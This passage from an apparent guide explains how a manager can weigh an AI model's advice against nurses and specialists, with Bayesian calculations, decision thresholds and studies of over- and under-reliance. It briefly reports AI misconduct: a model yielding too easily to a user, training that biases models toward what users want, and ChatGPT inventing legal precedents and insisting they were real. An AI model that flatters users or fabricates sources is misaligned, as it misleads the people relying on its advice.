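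P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

A highly capable model without local facts is closer to an analyst-expert, though it is also a kind of database-expert on published medicine. Its first answer was like the 5% forecast because the model lacked the manager's information about the villages and the bus. By adding the local facts and asking again, he gets something close to P′(H | X) directly and doesn't have to guess how the bus would have changed the model's answer.

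The manager can also test whether he should have deferred to the first answer. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* argues that if an expert deserves deference, learning what evidence the expert had shouldn't change that. If the manager trusts the answer less when he considers how little he had told the model about the ward, he should not have been deferring to it.

The analyst formula is limited by what the nurse can put into words, because the manager can't add the rest. It also depends on the model using the new facts well, and the model that reasoned from a parrot's feathers to a blood disorder failed to do this. Elga himself thinks complete trust in anyone's judgement is rarely justified.

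An advisor's probability sometimes combines its reading of the case with a prior belief that you have reason to reject. Roussos describes a remedy that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for medicine. A pathologist's probability for a diagnosis depends on both the test result and what the pathologist believed beforehand. A physician who knows the patient may want only the Bayes factor, which is the number by which the test result multiplies the odds. Forensic scientists have a similar convention. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) quotes a suggested wording for paternity cases, in which the expert leaves the starting odds to the court and says only that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times".

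The manager could do the same with a model that reads a patient's notes and estimates a 25% chance of a return within a month. If the model started from a national rate of 10%, the notes moved its odds from 1:9 to 1:3, a factor of 3. If 20% of such patients return at his hospital, the local odds are 1:4, and multiplying by 3 gives 3:4, or about 43%. This works only if the model's estimates have a good record and it did start from 10%.

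### A yes-or-no question

If the manager doesn't trust the model's percentages, he can use just its answer and its measured accuracy. Suppose an 82-year-old woman is about to leave the ward, and about 30% of patients as frail as she is come back within a month. The model reads her notes and says yes, she will come back. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(model says yes | she returns) / P(model says yes | she doesn't)

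The starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the model is right 85% of the time whichever answer is true, its advice multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The new odds are about 2.43, which is a probability of 2.43/3.43, or 71%.

The manager may not know how accurate the model is for this patient. Perhaps it scored 85% on his old cases, but few of those patients were as frail as she is, and he thinks its accuracy for her could be as low as 65%.

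| Model's accuracy, whichever answer is true | Factor | Chance that she returns |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.7 | 71% |
| 65% | 1.9 | 44% |
| 85% or 65%, each equally likely | 3 | 56% |
| 50%, no better than a coin | 1 | 30% |

In the third row, the model's average accuracy is 75%, so the factor is 0.75/0.25. In the second row, the model is right about two times in three and predicts that the patient will return, but the patient is still more likely not to, because most such patients don't. This is a numerical example of Ward's point about experts.

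The manager needs separate accuracy figures for patients who return and patients who don't, because the calculation assumed that the model is equally accurate for both. A model that readily answers yes might be right about 95% of the patients who return but only 55% of those who don't. Those figures also average 75%, but the factor becomes 0.95/0.45, or 2.1, and the chance that she returns is 48% instead of 56%.

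He should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The 30% comes from patients about as frail as she is, so if the model's answer was yes only because she is frail, it gives him no reason to change that figure.

Now a geriatrician (a specialist in the care of old people) examines her and says she won't come back. He is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient comes back. His "no" multiplies the odds that she will by 0.20/0.80, or one quarter. If his errors are independent of the model's, the probability that she comes back falls from 56% to 24%. That is below the manager's initial 30%, because the geriatrician is more accurate than the model, which is right 75% of the time on average.

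### When advisors make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption is often that the two opinions are independent. The model and the geriatrician may both have relied on a note that wrongly says the patient lives with her daughter, or the geriatrician may have read the model's answer before he saw the patient.

With independent errors, they are both wrong in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cases. Suppose that they share sources and are both wrong in 15%, while each is still right as often as before. The model alone is then right in only 5% of cases, and the geriatrician alone in 10%, so a disagreement favours him by 2 to 1. They are both right in the other 70%. The chance that she returns becomes:

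| What they say | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model says yes, geriatrician says no | 24% | 18% |
| Both say yes | 84% | 67% |

Shared errors have a larger effect when the two advisors agree. With the geriatrician's yes alone, the chance would be 63%. Adding the model's yes raises it to 84% if their errors are independent, but only to 67% if they share this many. The manager should be especially cautious when two general-purpose models agree, since they have probably learned from much of the same text.

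When they disagree, shared errors strengthen the case for the more accurate advisor, because the less accurate one is alone in its mistakes more often. The calculation can't tell the manager whether the geriatrician saw something in this patient that the model missed. (Finding the reason for a disagreement is a separate task.)

### A numerical estimate

Many questions call for a number. Suppose the manager wants to know how many bed-nights a month the ward would free by dropping its rule. The member of staff who allocates beds estimates 60, and the model estimates 100. He can combine the two with a weighted average in which

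model's weight = (human error)² / ((human error)² + (model's error)²)

Here "error" means the typical size of an advisor's past errors on similar estimates, calculated as the square root of the average squared error. With a human error of 15 and a model error of 10, the model's weight is 225/(225 + 100) = 0.69. If the model's error is 30, its weight is 225/(225 + 900) = 0.20. The human estimate gets the remaining weight.

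| Model's typical error | Model's weight | Combined estimate | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 88 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 68 | 13.4 |

In the first row the model is the better estimator, and following it outright gives a typical error of 10. Combining the two advisors' estimates reduces that to 8.3 because some of their errors cancel out. The track-record argument doesn't cover this possibility because it deals with yes-or-no questions, which have no answer in between.

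In the second row, even an inaccurate model slightly improves the human estimate. But if the manager gave the two estimates equal weight, his typical error would be 16.8, which is worse than not asking the model at all.

The formula assumes that the manager knows each advisor's typical error from past estimates of the same kind, and that neither advisor consistently estimates too high or too low. If the model doesn't know that village patients can't get home in the evening, it will overestimate the free beds every time, and no choice of weights will correct its estimate. The briefing should therefore come before the weighting.

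The third assumption is that the errors are independent. If they have a correlation of r, the weight becomes

(h² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

where h is the human's typical error and m is the model's. With a correlation of 0.5, the better model's weight rises from 0.69 to 0.86. The worse model's weight falls from 0.20 to zero, so the manager should ignore its estimate entirely.

People sometimes average probabilities in the same way, which Roussos calls a form of partial deference. Averaging is reasonable when two advisors have judged the same evidence, but it is too cautious when they have separate evidence, because the average can never be higher than both probabilities. In the earlier case, the manager and the model each moved from 50% to 70%, so averaging would leave the manager at 70% when the evidence supports 84%.

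### How sure to be before acting

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an action brings a benefit B if the answer is yes and does harm C if the answer is no. It is worth taking if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that the probability p has to exceed

C / (B + C)

For the 82-year-old patient, one cheap action is to send a community nurse to her home. Suppose the visit does nine times as much good, on average, if she would otherwise have come back as it wastes if she wouldn't have. The threshold for sending the nurse is then 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. Since 71%, 56% and 24% are all above that, the manager should arrange the visit and doesn't need to find out whether the model or the geriatrician is right.

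Moving her permanently into a care home is much harder to undo. If a needless move does three times as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is 75%, and even the model's highest accuracy is too low to justify the move. Criminal courts require even more certainty, which is another reason the ear-print witness's confidence should not have been enough.

The manager can treat the discharge rule the same way. The numbers here are invented, but choosing numbers requires him to state what he thinks is at stake. Suppose dropping the rule permanently would bring 10 units of benefit if doing so is safe and 40 units of harm if it isn't. He would need to be at least 80% sure that it is safe. After reading the studies and listening to the nurse, he thinks the chance is about 50%, so he should not drop the rule.

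The eight-week trial has a different threshold. Suppose it brings 2 units of benefit if the change is safe and 4 of harm if it isn't. If the trial goes well, he will drop the rule and gain the other 10. A trial that always gave the right answer would be worth running if p × 12 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, which is true when p is above 25%.

But a trial with 40 patients could miss a rise in readmissions. If the chance of that is 30% and he would then drop the rule for good, the expected harm in the unsafe case rises from 4 to 4 + 0.3 × 40 = 16, and the threshold rises to 57%. If he puts the chance that dropping the rule is safe at 50%, the trial is worth running only if the chance of a miss is below 20%. He could get it below 20% by enrolling more patients, or reduce the harm of a miss by continuing to count readmissions after the trial and bringing the rule back if they rise.

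## Settle a conflict between the AI and the specialists

The manager can use the formulas for combining opinions to decide how far to move between the model's view and the nurse's, but not to find out why the two disagree. If he finds the reason, he may not have to choose between them. Much of this takes no medical training. He can work out what the disagreement is about, ask each side what would change its answer, and look for something he can check. If that fails, he has to judge the advisors instead of the advice, and a second specialist can help.

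### Find out what the disagreement is about

Two advisors may disagree because they have different facts, draw different conclusions from the same facts, or have different priorities. Suppose a model recommends that a landlord replace a boiler, and a heating engineer recommends repairing it. The model's advice may assume the boiler is twenty years old, while the engineer has read the plate on its side and knows it is eight. A photograph of the plate would settle that disagreement. If they agree on its age but not on how long such boilers last, the landlord needs repair records for similar boilers. If both predict a breakdown within three winters, the engineer may give more weight to saving the landlord money, and the model's advice may give more weight to the tenants' comfort. Then neither is mistaken, and the landlord has to decide.

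A practical way to find where the AI and the specialists disagree is to break each view into short claims and ask both to mark every claim as true, false or unknown. Each side should also confirm that the list states its view correctly.

### Ask what would change each side's mind

A useful answer names something people can check before the decision is due. The engineer might say he would replace the boiler if the heat exchanger had cracked, and he can inspect the exchanger that afternoon.

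Some answers are much less useful. In *Deference for Bayesians*, Halstead (2021) argued that minimum wages almost certainly reduce employers' demand for labour. When a reader asked what would change that view, Halstead suggested an extremely well-run randomised trial that found no effect from a $10 increase. Hardly any government would run such a trial, so new evidence was unlikely to settle the argument. Halstead may still be right, but an onlooker has little reason to wait for the next study.

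A model will usually name something that would change its recommendation, but it may also give way too easily, as Claude did over the staff discount in the office shop. The manager can check for this by repeating his test of the briefing, this time adding only that an experienced nurse disagrees. If that changes the recommendation as much as the time of the last bus did, the model is responding to the nurse's status, and he learns very little from the change.

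### Look for something you can check

Disagreements over calculations are the easiest to settle, and the specialist is not always right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, who had already worked out the answers. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and software tools, solved 49. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the specialists'. When the specialists rechecked their work, they found subtle mistakes, and in every case their corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

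The AIs also made errors in the same test. Without web search, Astra rejected two problems as impossible although they had solutions. On a four-dimensional problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. Someone who knows no physics could have caught that last error by asking the AI and the specialists to write out their steps and looking for the first one where they differed. Two other problems did not specify a convention, so Chandra and colleagues accepted answers that followed different ones.

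This method would have missed any mistake that Astra and a specialist both made, because their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check them again.

A check also has to test the claim people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. As with the Riemann hypothesis, a computer could check every step. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. In the committee's public statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the hard question was whether the AI had proved the theorem OpenAI announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills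 theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

The experts therefore accepted the result, but they found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. No proof checker could have detected this, because it concerns the history of the field. A layperson who assumed that a correct result must also be new, or that an unoriginal one must be wrong, would have misjudged at least one of the two.

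Most disagreements at work can't be settled by a proof or a calculation, but a record of similar cases or a small trial can settle them, though more slowly. Both sides should write down the result they expect before they look at the record or run the trial, because almost any result is easy to explain away afterwards.

### Judge the advisors when you can't check the answer

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and these kinds of evidence vary more in usefulness when one of the two is an AI.

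**Arguments.** A novice can seldom tell whether an expert's premises are true, but he can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fair, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. He trusts quick, smooth replies much less, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Answering every objection loses most of its value as a sign of expertise when a model does it, because a model can produce a reply to any objection in seconds. In the Avianca case, ChatGPT invented precedents and then assured the lawyer they were real. The nurse, who can't put what she sees into words, would lose a debate with any model whether or not she was right about the patients.

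An outsider can still use the parts of an argument that they can verify. Goldman calls these statements exoteric, and those that only insiders can assess esoteric. If a model's case for evening discharge includes a bus that doesn't run, the manager knows the model is wrong about the bus and has a reason to check the rest of its case more carefully.

**Agreement.** Goldman warns against simply counting experts. A guru's hundred followers add nothing to the guru's word if they believe whatever he does. In Goldman's analysis, once one advisor has endorsed a claim, a second advisor's agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

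P(second agrees | first endorses it, claim true) / P(second agrees | first endorses it, claim false)

The followers agree with the first advisor whether it is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and their agreement doesn't change the odds that it is right. Suppose a second AI model would agree with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.2. An engineer who inspects the boiler himself might agree 90% of the time when the first advisor is right but only 30% of the time when it is wrong, so his agreement multiplies the odds by 3.

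Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. One possible exception is a group that chose its leader after watching him be right for years. The group's loyalty would give a newcomer who didn't know his record some evidence that he is reliable. That seems correct, but it helps little with AI models, because their users often can't tell whether the answers they accepted were right.

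**Appraisals and credentials.** A medical degree means other doctors have examined someone's knowledge and watched them work. A model that passes the written exams has met only part of that standard. The nearest equivalent to the degree is an appraisal by a specialist who has used the model on similar questions for some time and seen how its answers turned out.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model has no salary, career or reputation to protect, which removes one reason to slant an answer but also a penalty for being wrong. A surgeon who is confidently mistaken in front of colleagues damages her reputation, so her willingness to commit to an answer is some evidence for it, in a way that a model's isn't.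 The company that trained the model still has interests, and training a model to be helpful can bias it towards what the user seems to want. The nurse may have interests too, if evening discharges would add to her work or if she would be blamed for a bad one.

Goldman thinks **track records** may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Almost nobody can assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. An advisor who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that the rest of us don't. This kind of evidence carries over best to AI because a model, unlike a nurse, can work through hundreds of old cases in an afternoon, though its record still covers only the kinds of question in the test.

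### Bring in a second specialist

A second specialist is most useful if she reaches her view separately. Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add support. She may have her own evidence, or she may hear the first expert's reasons, think of possible flaws that the first expert never considered, and find that they aren't real. Neither applies if she asks the same model and passes on its answer, so the manager should ask whether she used a model.

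He should give her the facts of the case first and ask for her recommendation in writing. She should read the two competing views only after that, unsigned, in random order, and edited to a similar length and layout. Otherwise she may side with a colleague out of loyalty, or with a famous model because it has just proved a theorem. She should also mark each claim separately, since she may think one side has the better facts and the other the better conclusion.

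Hiding who wrote each view won't always work, because a remark about how a patient looked getting out of a chair obviously came from someone in the room. Even so, a specialist who has put her own judgment in writing before reading either view is harder to sway.

### Ask what outsiders can't know

Specialists know some things that an outsider or a model could not look up in any source. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had searched DNA databases and found an enzyme system with repeated sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), Claude's agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude did the work "with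 only high-level direction from our scientists" and that the system's function is still unknown.

Then a specialist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how original the discovery was. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes him as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

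The public evidence doesn't show how much guidance Claude had. Two groups looking for unusual enzyme systems could have found the same one independently, in which case each finding would support the other. If the Copenhagen work influenced the search, the match would be much weaker confirmation.

No search of the published literature in September could have revealed the overlap. Searches also usually miss ideas that specialists have tried and dropped, since people rarely write those up. When a model's proposal looks new, the easiest check is to ask a specialist whether anyone has tried it before.

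### When the specialists seem to have missed something obvious

Halstead worries about the opposite error, in which people defer too much to specialists who ignore strong reasons from outside the published studies. Halstead calls this habit of ignoring outside reasons "myopic empiricism", a term from the economist Bryan Caplan. Early in the Covid pandemic, leading health bodies doubted that masks worked, partly because some observational studies had found no effect. Yet everyone agreed that the virus spread in droplets from the mouth and nose, and a mask plainly blocks some of them. Almost half of EU countries kept the AstraZeneca vaccine from people over 65, partly because the trial had too little data on them. The vaccine worked well in younger people, and Halstead saw no reason to expect that to change abruptly at 65. Halstead advises trusting specialists about what the studies found,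 and treating the studies as one input among several.

Halstead defends this with Bayes' rule, using the minimum wage. Start 98% sure that minimum wages reduce the demand for labour. Then a study finds no effect. Suppose such a result has a 30% chance of appearing if the effect is real, because the studies are poor, and a 70% chance if it isn't. The new probability is

(0.98 × 0.3) / (0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7) = 95.5%

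so one study should hardly change anyone's mind. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the 98%. Someone who starts at 70% ends at 50%.

One commenter called 98% confidence extremely unreasonable for an amateur, who would have to believe that all the specialists' thought and debate had less than a 2% chance of changing his mind. Halstead replied that 98% was too low, because the only theoretical exception was a labour market in which employers face little competition for workers, and that was "obviously not the case". Another commenter pointed out that people prefer jobs close to home, so a nearby shop does face less competition for workers. The exchange shows how a prior can feel overwhelming to someone who has dismissed a possibility that other people find ordinary, though it doesn't settle what minimum wages do.

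The mask example is also weaker than it looks. According to a third commenter, nearly all the official advice that people remember as "masks don't work" recommended masks for people who were infected, so some of the apparent foolishness came from how the advice was summarized.

Halstead still has a point about specialists who treat the absence of a study as the absence of any reason. But someone who can't judge a field usually can't judge which of his own reasons are strong in it, and a model can give him a plausible reason for almost any position. He can ask the specialists what they think of his reason. If they have a specific answer, such as the shop close to home, his reason was weaker than he thought. If they can only repeat that nobody has studied the question, he has better grounds for giving his reason some weight.

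### The manager, the model and the nurse

In the hospital, the model's first answer relied on published studies, and the nurse supplied the obvious reason the studies left out, which was the last bus. Once the briefing includes the local facts, the manager can list where the model's answer still differs from the nurse's.

| Point in dispute | Kind of disagreement | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
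| Can village patients get home after five? | Fact | The bus timetable |
| How many beds does the rule block? | Fact | The ward's records for recent months |
| Do the studies apply to patients like these? | Reasoning | A geriatrician from another hospital, who doesn't know whose view is whose |
| Can the nurse tell who will get worse overnight? | Fact | A test on the ward |
| How much risk to one patient is worth a bed for another? | Values | The hospital's leaders, who answer for the choice |

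He should also ask the nurse why the ward has the rule and whether it ever operated without it. If the ward adopted the rule after two bad discharges, he can look up what went wrong in each and whether the model's criteria would have kept those patients in the hospital.

Suppose he then asks each side what would change its position. The nurse says she would accept evening discharge for people who live in town if she could still keep back those who don't look right. The model, given the same proposal, recommends relying on the clinical criteria alone, but would add her veto if there were evidence that she notices something the criteria miss. They now agree about most patients, and the ward can test the remaining question of whether she notices something the criteria miss.

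The present rule makes the test easy, because every patient over 75 who is still there at four o'clock already stays the night. For six weeks, someone notes at four which of these patients meet the model's criteria, and the nurse separately lists those she would keep. The next morning, a doctor who hasn't seen the nurse's list records which patients needed treatment overnight that they couldn't have had at home. The nurse must still tell the night staff about any specific worry, and they may then watch those patients more closely. The doctor should therefore count only clear events, such as a patient needing oxygen or an emergency call.

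Suppose 80 patients meet the criteria and the nurse would have kept 16 of them. Five of those 16 need such treatment, compared with 3 of the other 64. If she had chosen her 16 at random, a result at least this good would occur less than one time in a hundred. The manager would have good reason to give her a veto before he sends anyone home early. If instead 1 of her 16 and 7 of the others needed treatment, he would have no evidence that her judgement adds anything to the criteria, though eight cases would be too few to prove that it adds nothing.

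The test leaves out whatever happens only at home, such as a fall on the stairs or a missed dose, so he would still need the small trial of evening discharge. The test also can't settle how to weigh a frail man's risk at home against a woman's night on a trolley. He may get opinions on that from both the nurse and the model, but neither has any special authority on it.

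## Guard against trusting too much or too little

Even if the manager works out how much weight the model's advice deserves, he may give it more or less. A fluent answer can lead him to disregard something he knows, and one bad answer can make him distrust a model that is usually right. Researchers have measured both errors and tested a few ways to reduce them.

### Two field experiments from 2023

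The best-known early trial took place at Boston Consulting Group. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On a product-development exercise, the consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the lower half of an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

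Consultants did worse on a brand-strategy case when they used GPT-4. They had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes, and GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed an important clue. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4. The figure was 60% for those who also got the introduction to prompting, which evidently didn't teach them when to disbelieve GPT-4.

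A trial in Kenya from the same period gave small-business owners general business advice from an AI assistant. The advice helped the stronger entrepreneurs and hurt the weaker ones, whereas the weaker consultants had gained most from GPT-4 on the product exercise. One plausible reason for the difference is that the consultants all did a set task that suited GPT-4. A business owner has to decide what to ask and which suggestions fit the business, and weaker owners may make those decisions badly.

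Both trials used AI from 2023, and a current model might well find the clue in the interview notes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three later trials of whether doctors make good use of AI advice. In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In 2025, it raised their scores on decisions about patient care but made them slower. In 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with it did not reliably beat the AI alone.

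### When the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random.

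In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The average confidence of people with AI was 77%, compared with 65% for those without. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time.

That last figure covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the AI. In the first experiment, they consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they followed it on 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong. Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the AI gave the answer that comes to mind first. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm.

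Access to the AI still helped on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, which is higher than 45.8%. If people behaved the same way however accurate the AI was, they would break even when its share of right answers, q, satisfied

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

This gives q = 36%. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that people trust AI too much, because whether they do depends on how often the AI is right. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of ordinary AI use.

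In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. When accuracy earned no money, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with it got 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. In the first experiment, 36% of responses were "I don't know" without AI, compared with 6% with it.

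The participants had no way to know that the AI's advice was wrong, and asking an AI about a well-known film is usually reasonable. The wrong advice therefore doesn't rule out sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. The better evidence of a problem is that people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

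Losing "I don't know" as an answer matters for the hospital too. Before he asked the model, the manager would have said he didn't know how the rule change would affect readmissions. He still doesn't know, because nobody has tested the model on that question.

### How far expertise protects people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested people using real AI errors, but chose the images to control how often the AI was wrong. In one experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether moles in 12 images were cancerous, and the AI was right about 10 of them. When a language model explained the AI's verdict, correct advice raised people's accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. When people saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6.

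The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Because the AI was usually right, people who read the explanations gained 7.7 points overall. If the AI had been right less than about 61% of the time and people had followed it as readily, they would have done better without it.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named skin diseases from photographs, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Zewe's MIT news report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that the clinicians caught the AI's errors, but the data don't clearly show this. Only 11.5% of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

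The researchers also tested 320 medical students and found more "deferential" people among them. A person counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, but each person saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time without deferring to the AI, so this measure partly reflects lack of skill rather than deference. The same problem affects Zewe's report that the most deferential people did worst without AI.

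*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how easily bad advice can mislead doctors, because its participants started with more right answers that bad advice could change. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each and got 70.8% right at first. They could then revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, an AI assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports.

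In 48 cases the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and the doctors gave up their right answer in 17 of them. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so other features of those cases may explain part of the gap. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

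### When experts reject good advice

The same doctors lost more right answers by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. They did not adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Their final accuracy was 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same cases, so the doctors would have done better on this test by copying it every time.

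That would be a poor rule for a clinic. The questions came from public test sets, which the underlying model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about newer cases, a version of CORA built on Llama 4 got 62% right. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient. But the result shows that experienced people can lose a good deal by relying on their own judgement.

Older research on advice found the same tendency. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's estimate, even when moving halfway would be more accurate. In the earlier example of freed bed-nights, if the model's typical error is 10, moving a third of the way from the human's 60 towards the model's 100 gives 73 instead of the best combined estimate, 88. This raises the typical error from 8.3 to 10.5.

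People can also give too much weight to mistakes they witness. Shaw and Nave cite research showing that people often use an algorithm less after they see it make an error. But a model that is right 90% of the time still gets one answer in ten wrong, so a single error is little help in deciding whether to keep using it. The manager should compare the model's record with that of whoever would replace it.

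### What makes an explanation convincing

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how experienced quiz players used AI in a real competition. The 23 players formed nine teams and chose partners from 16 AI systems, mostly built on models from 2024 and 2025. In one part of each game, the team gave its own answer, saw two AIs' answers with their confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

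The teams' own answers were right 42.6% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI partner's answers 59.2%. The teams' final answers were right 81.4% of the time, more than the 77.5% that a perfect choice between the two AIs would have achieved. Much of this success probably came from the questions, which the writers designed so that people and AI would have different strengths. A person who knows something the AI doesn't has more to add than a doctor who answers the same exam question as the AI from the same textbooks.

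The teams seldom trusted the AIs too little or too much. They failed to adopt right answers (3.7%) more often than they dropped right answers for wrong ones (1.5%). But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer about 60% of the time. The strongest teams tended to trust the AIs too little and the weakest too much, although nine teams are too few to establish a general pattern.

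Gor and colleagues then compared the features of an explanation that predicted whether the AI was right with those that predicted whether the team chose it:

| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | How often the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | The AI's answer was right | 76% |
| Coherent reasoning | The AI's answer was right | 72% |
| Contains quotations | The team chose the answer | 70% |
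| Wording close in meaning to the question | The team chose the answer | 66% |

Grounding in evidence, such as a specific clue in the question, was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors of both. A language model rated understanding and coherence and may have known some of the answers, so a person using those two features might do worse. The confidence scores were little help, as teams were right 52.3% of the time when they based a decision on them.

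The manager could easily make the same mistake. If the model's answer repeats his phrases about patients over 75 and discharge after four, it will seem to fit his ward. He should check whether the recommendation would change without those phrases, and whether each step follows from a fact he can find in the briefing or the studies.

### Losing what only you know

People can also be so persuaded by a model's reasoning that they underuse what they alone know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to play hiring managers. At first, the participants and the AI both had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer might learn. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. A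 formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined which candidates were worth hiring.

For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a short version of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw a long version.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the AI in the second half | Gain in accuracy from the first half to the second |
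|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants still used most of what they knew, but those who saw the reasoning gained two or three points less from that knowledge. Part of that difference may only reflect their higher starting accuracy, which left less room for improvement. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when people had no private information. The effect may differ for real recruiters who have met the candidates.

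In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue against asking models for reasons at all, because the displayed reasoning may not be what produced the answer and it makes a model look like an authority. That goes too far for the manager, because the reasons contain claims he can check, such as whether a bus runs. But he doesn't have to show them to everyone. He can check them himself and ask the nurse which patients worry her before she reads any of the reasoning.

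### What helps

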